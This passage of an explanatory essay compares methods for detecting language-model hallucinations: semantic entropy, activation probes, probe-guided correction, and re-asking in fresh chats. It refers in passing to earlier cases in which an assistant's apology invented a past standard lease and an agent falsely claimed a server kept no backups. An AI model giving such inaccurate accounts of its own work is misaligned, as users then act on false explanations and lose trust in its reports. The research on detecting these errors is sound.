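Semantic entropy detects errors that vary, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. They acknowledge that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* uses "confabulations" for nearly the opposite, errors that persist. To identify them, the study rewords each question without adding hints, and varies the instructions and the randomness of the sampling. An error is recoverable if any of these changes produces a correct answer, and persistent otherwise. About ten rewordings are usually enough for a stable result.

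The study sorted the errors of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions:

| Instructions | Persistent | Recoverable | Never correct, but doubtful at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only ask for an answer | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Also try "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Most of the persistent errors moved to the last column once the models were explicitly allowed to express doubt. However, a single doubtful reply was enough to move a question, so the models may still have answered confidently most of the time.

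Sampling fails to detect an error when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, but a model can be persistently wrong without repeating itself. A model that has never seen someone's birthday may give ten different wrong dates, and sampling would detect the problem because the entropy is high. An error can also be recoverable and still have low entropy. If nine answers describe the standard lease and one correctly denies that it existed, the entropy is only 0.33.

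The study's results fit this. When the instructions only asked for an answer, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed, on average, 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the recoverable ones. When the models were allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed 50% of the persistent errors the models still asserted. These averages are rough because the detectors differed widely. The distinction between persistent and recoverable errors mattered more for correcting errors than for detecting them. The same methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected but only 4% of the persistent ones.

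Errors that repeat exactly can be common. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answer about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings, then collected eight more answers to each question. When all eight agreed with the original, the answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Semantic entropy would have been close to zero for each of those errors.

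### Probes for invented names and dates

A probe reads the model's activations rather than comparing its answers, so it might catch an error the model repeats every time. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details as a model writes them.

Obeso and colleagues first had models write long answers to questions on topics such as law, science and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two labels as invented, so they probably misclassified some obscure but real entities. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, the labelling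 procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest probe calculates a score for each token $i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b),$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations at one late layer, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because often only one of them is wrong, such as the last digits of a year. A stronger version also trains adapters, small additions to the network that make the relevant information easier to read.

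For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC scores were:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (not used in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (not used in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Farquhar and colleagues had found the reverse, with a simple probe scoring 0.69 and semantic entropy 0.79. But they trained their probe on only 400 examples per question set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 answers. The long-answer tests also required an adapted version of semantic entropy, and a better adaptation may exist. On short trivia answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods nearly tied, at 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.92 for the simple probe. Probes have the clearest advantage in long text that mixes true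 and false details, such as an apology with several claims.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can still flag more real entities than invented ones. When set to wrongly flag 10% of real entities, the best probes caught about 70% of the invented ones in long answers. Suppose an apology contains ten names and dates, one of which is invented. On average, the probe would flag 0.7 invented entities and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to make a model stop and decline to answer, the model hallucinated meaningfully less but also lost about half of its correct answers.

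The probe should work better on the tenant's case than on the agents' cases, because the tenant's case contains an invented entity, the "old national standard lease", and a date, 2023. "This server keeps no backups" contains no invented entity. In the Mythos 5 release incident, the alert and the user's change were both real, and only the connection between them was false. Obeso and colleagues name this kind of error as the main weakness of their approach.

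### Whether probes work elsewhere

A probe trained on one model's activations can also classify text that another model wrote. In tests with five open models, this usually lowered the AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. A company without access to a commercial chatbot's activations could therefore run the chatbot's replies through an open model and apply the probe to that model's activations. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the model processing the text hadn't learned enough to distinguish unusual facts from false claims. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) develops this cross-model approach with detectors that mark where each hallucinated passage begins and continues, though its test data comes from small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

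Probes transfer less reliably between kinds of text. Obeso and colleagues' probes did well on medical answers absent from their training data, but probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones. Wang trained a different kind of probe, which averages the activations over a whole answer to produce a single result. Moving it from one set of financial questions to another lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.16, which typically left it worse than simpler signals from the model's output. An apology differs from both encyclopaedic answers and financial calculations, so a probe would need testing on apologies before anyone relied on it.

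On familiar questions, Wang's probes did detect some errors that sampling can't. Among answers on which all eight repeats agreed, the probes scored 0.70 to 0.77, while the best single output signal scored 0.55 to 0.62. In a pilot, Wang trained a probe on a copy of one model with random parameters, which can't have learned anything about finance. It still scored 0.63 by picking up surface features of the text. That is a fairer baseline than 0.5, so the trained models add something, but less than the raw scores suggest.

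The probes of Zhou and colleagues also judge whole answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each model's best probe beat the best output signal by about 0.14 or 0.15, compared with only 0.01 to 0.04 on ordinary trivia. This difference fits the idea that internal signals help most with errors a model makes consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* similarly found that internal signals were the best uncertainty signals for persistent errors. But the comparison by Zhou and colleagues didn't include the questions with misleading passages, so it doesn't show whether a probe would catch a falsehood the model had taken from its context.

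A probe's usefulness also depends on what it learned to predict. Yang and Jia's belief probe, for example, predicted retraction much better than correctness. A probe that detects a model's momentary belief would miss any false claim that the model represents as true while writing it.

### Probes and the model's own corrections

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, came closer to testing self-criticism. They used one probe to find the factual claims in long answers from Gemma 3 12B and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, they showed it to the model in a separate context and asked the model to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes scored the retractions and corrections, and they trained the model on those scores.

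They counted a retraction or correction as successful only if it dealt with the specific error and *added no new hallucination*. This is the condition that the tenant's assistant failed. According to the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, the outcome for every 100 hallucinations by the trained model was roughly:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| The probes missed the false claim | 44 |
| The model corrected it | 12 |
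| The model retracted it | 20 |
| The model mishandled it | 24 |

Even after training, the model mishandled 42% of the false claims that the probes caught. That 42% includes both corrections that introduced a new falsehood and other failures, such as defending the original claim, so it isn't the rate of false claims inside correct admissions. Prasad and colleagues already have the kind of data needed to calculate that rate.

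Their results are also some evidence against the idea that self-criticism encourages invention. When they inserted the corrections into the answer and let the model continue, the rest of the answer contained fewer hallucinations. This accounted for 35 percentage points of the overall 58% reduction, more than the corrections themselves contributed. They suggest that seeing corrections made the model more cautious. But the corrections interrupted factual articles, and they were the best of 32 attempts according to the probes, whereas an assistant's explanation to an annoyed user isn't selected this way.

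The probes were also better at picking corrections than the model's own written grades. When Gemma graded up to 256 possible corrections from 1 to 10, picking the one with the highest grade helped only slightly. Picking with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher. The activations can therefore contain information about a correction's quality that doesn't appear in the model's answer when someone asks for it.

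### Asking again in a fresh conversation

The tenant can't read activations, but she can ask about the lease again in a new chat, as in the rough test for lying. A new chat also leaves out the false story, whose presence in the context made agreement between answers misleading.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) suggests that asking a model about relevant facts separately can expose many errors. The study had models choose which of two candidates fit a description, and asked separately about the two facts that decided the answer. In the cases where one configuration of Claude chose the wrong candidate, it got both facts right 61% of the time and lacked both at most 5.5% of the time.

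*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for errors of this kind. In one example, a model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The second condition rules out Clapton, but the model picked him anyway, perhaps because it associates the record company more strongly with him. The paper's detector removes the word that most influenced the choice and runs the question again. If the first answer was wrong, the model often switches to the correct one, but if it was right, the model tends to show no clear preference. The detector scored 0.91 on questions where the model had the relevant knowledge.

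Both studies deal with facts that a model has learned, but in the tenant's case the model may have nothing to recall. Tong and colleagues' method also needs two candidate answers, which an apology doesn't supply. Still, both studies show that the wording around a question can hide knowledge that a separate question brings out.

It seems better for the tenant to ask an open question than to paste in the claim and ask if it is true. Wang tried the second approach, showing each model its own answer in a new prompt and asking for a verdict of true or false. On the company filings, this scored 0.66 to 0.70, against 0.76 to 0.79 for the probes. Farquhar and colleagues got 0.70 from a similar question and 0.79 from comparing fresh answers. The tenant might therefore ask, "What rules have set the notice period for tenants here, now and in the past?", and add that the model should say if it doesn't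 know. She could repeat this in several new chats and compare the replies:

| Replies in fresh conversations | What they suggest |
|---|---|
| Most imply that there was no standard lease | The earlier conversation probably led the model to a claim it can contradict |
| They describe different past rules | The model is guessing |
| Most express ignorance | The apology claimed more than the model could support |
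| Most describe the same standard lease | The claim is true, or the model is consistently wrong |

The last result is the only one she learns nothing from, because the model's answers don't show which of the two it is. The other results give her reason to doubt the claim but don't prove it false, since a model can also deny something true. A few chats are also a small sample. Even if ten replies all agree, the model could still give a different answer up to about a quarter of the time (the 95% upper limit).

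For an agent, a completely fresh conversation would remove the evidence along with the agent's explanation, because it wouldn't include which server the agent was using or what the commands returned. The user would need to copy over the log without the explanation. If the log contains nothing about backups, ten replies that all rule out recovery would reflect an assumption about such systems rather than information about this one.

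### Access and remaining risk

The methods differ in what they judge and who can use them:

| Method | Gives a verdict on | Access needed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | A whole short answer, or each claim after splitting | Repeated questions to the model | Short answers and biographies |
| Entity probe | Each name, date or similar detail | Activations of the writing model, or of another model reading the text | Long factual and medical answers, trivia, mathematics |
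| Averaged probe | A whole answer | Activations of the writing model | General and financial questions |
| Probe followed by correction | Each claim | Activations, plus training for the best results | Long factual answers and the model's corrections |
| Separate questions | Each claim the user asks about | An ordinary chat | Choices between two candidates |

Among these tests, only the corrections studied by Prasad and colleagues involved self-criticism, and they responded to a probe's alarm rather than a user's complaint. Most of the experiments also used single questions, while an apology comes after at least one exchange.

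Even a detector that worked as well on apologies as the best entity probes do on long answers would not make an important check unnecessary. Take the earlier example of a claim that deleted data can't be restored, which had a 20% chance of being false. If the detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, a claim that it doesn't flag still has a chance of

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} = 7.7\%$$

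of being false. The check would then avoid an expected loss of about $385 per minute, down from $1,000 but still far more than a few minutes of anyone's time is worth.
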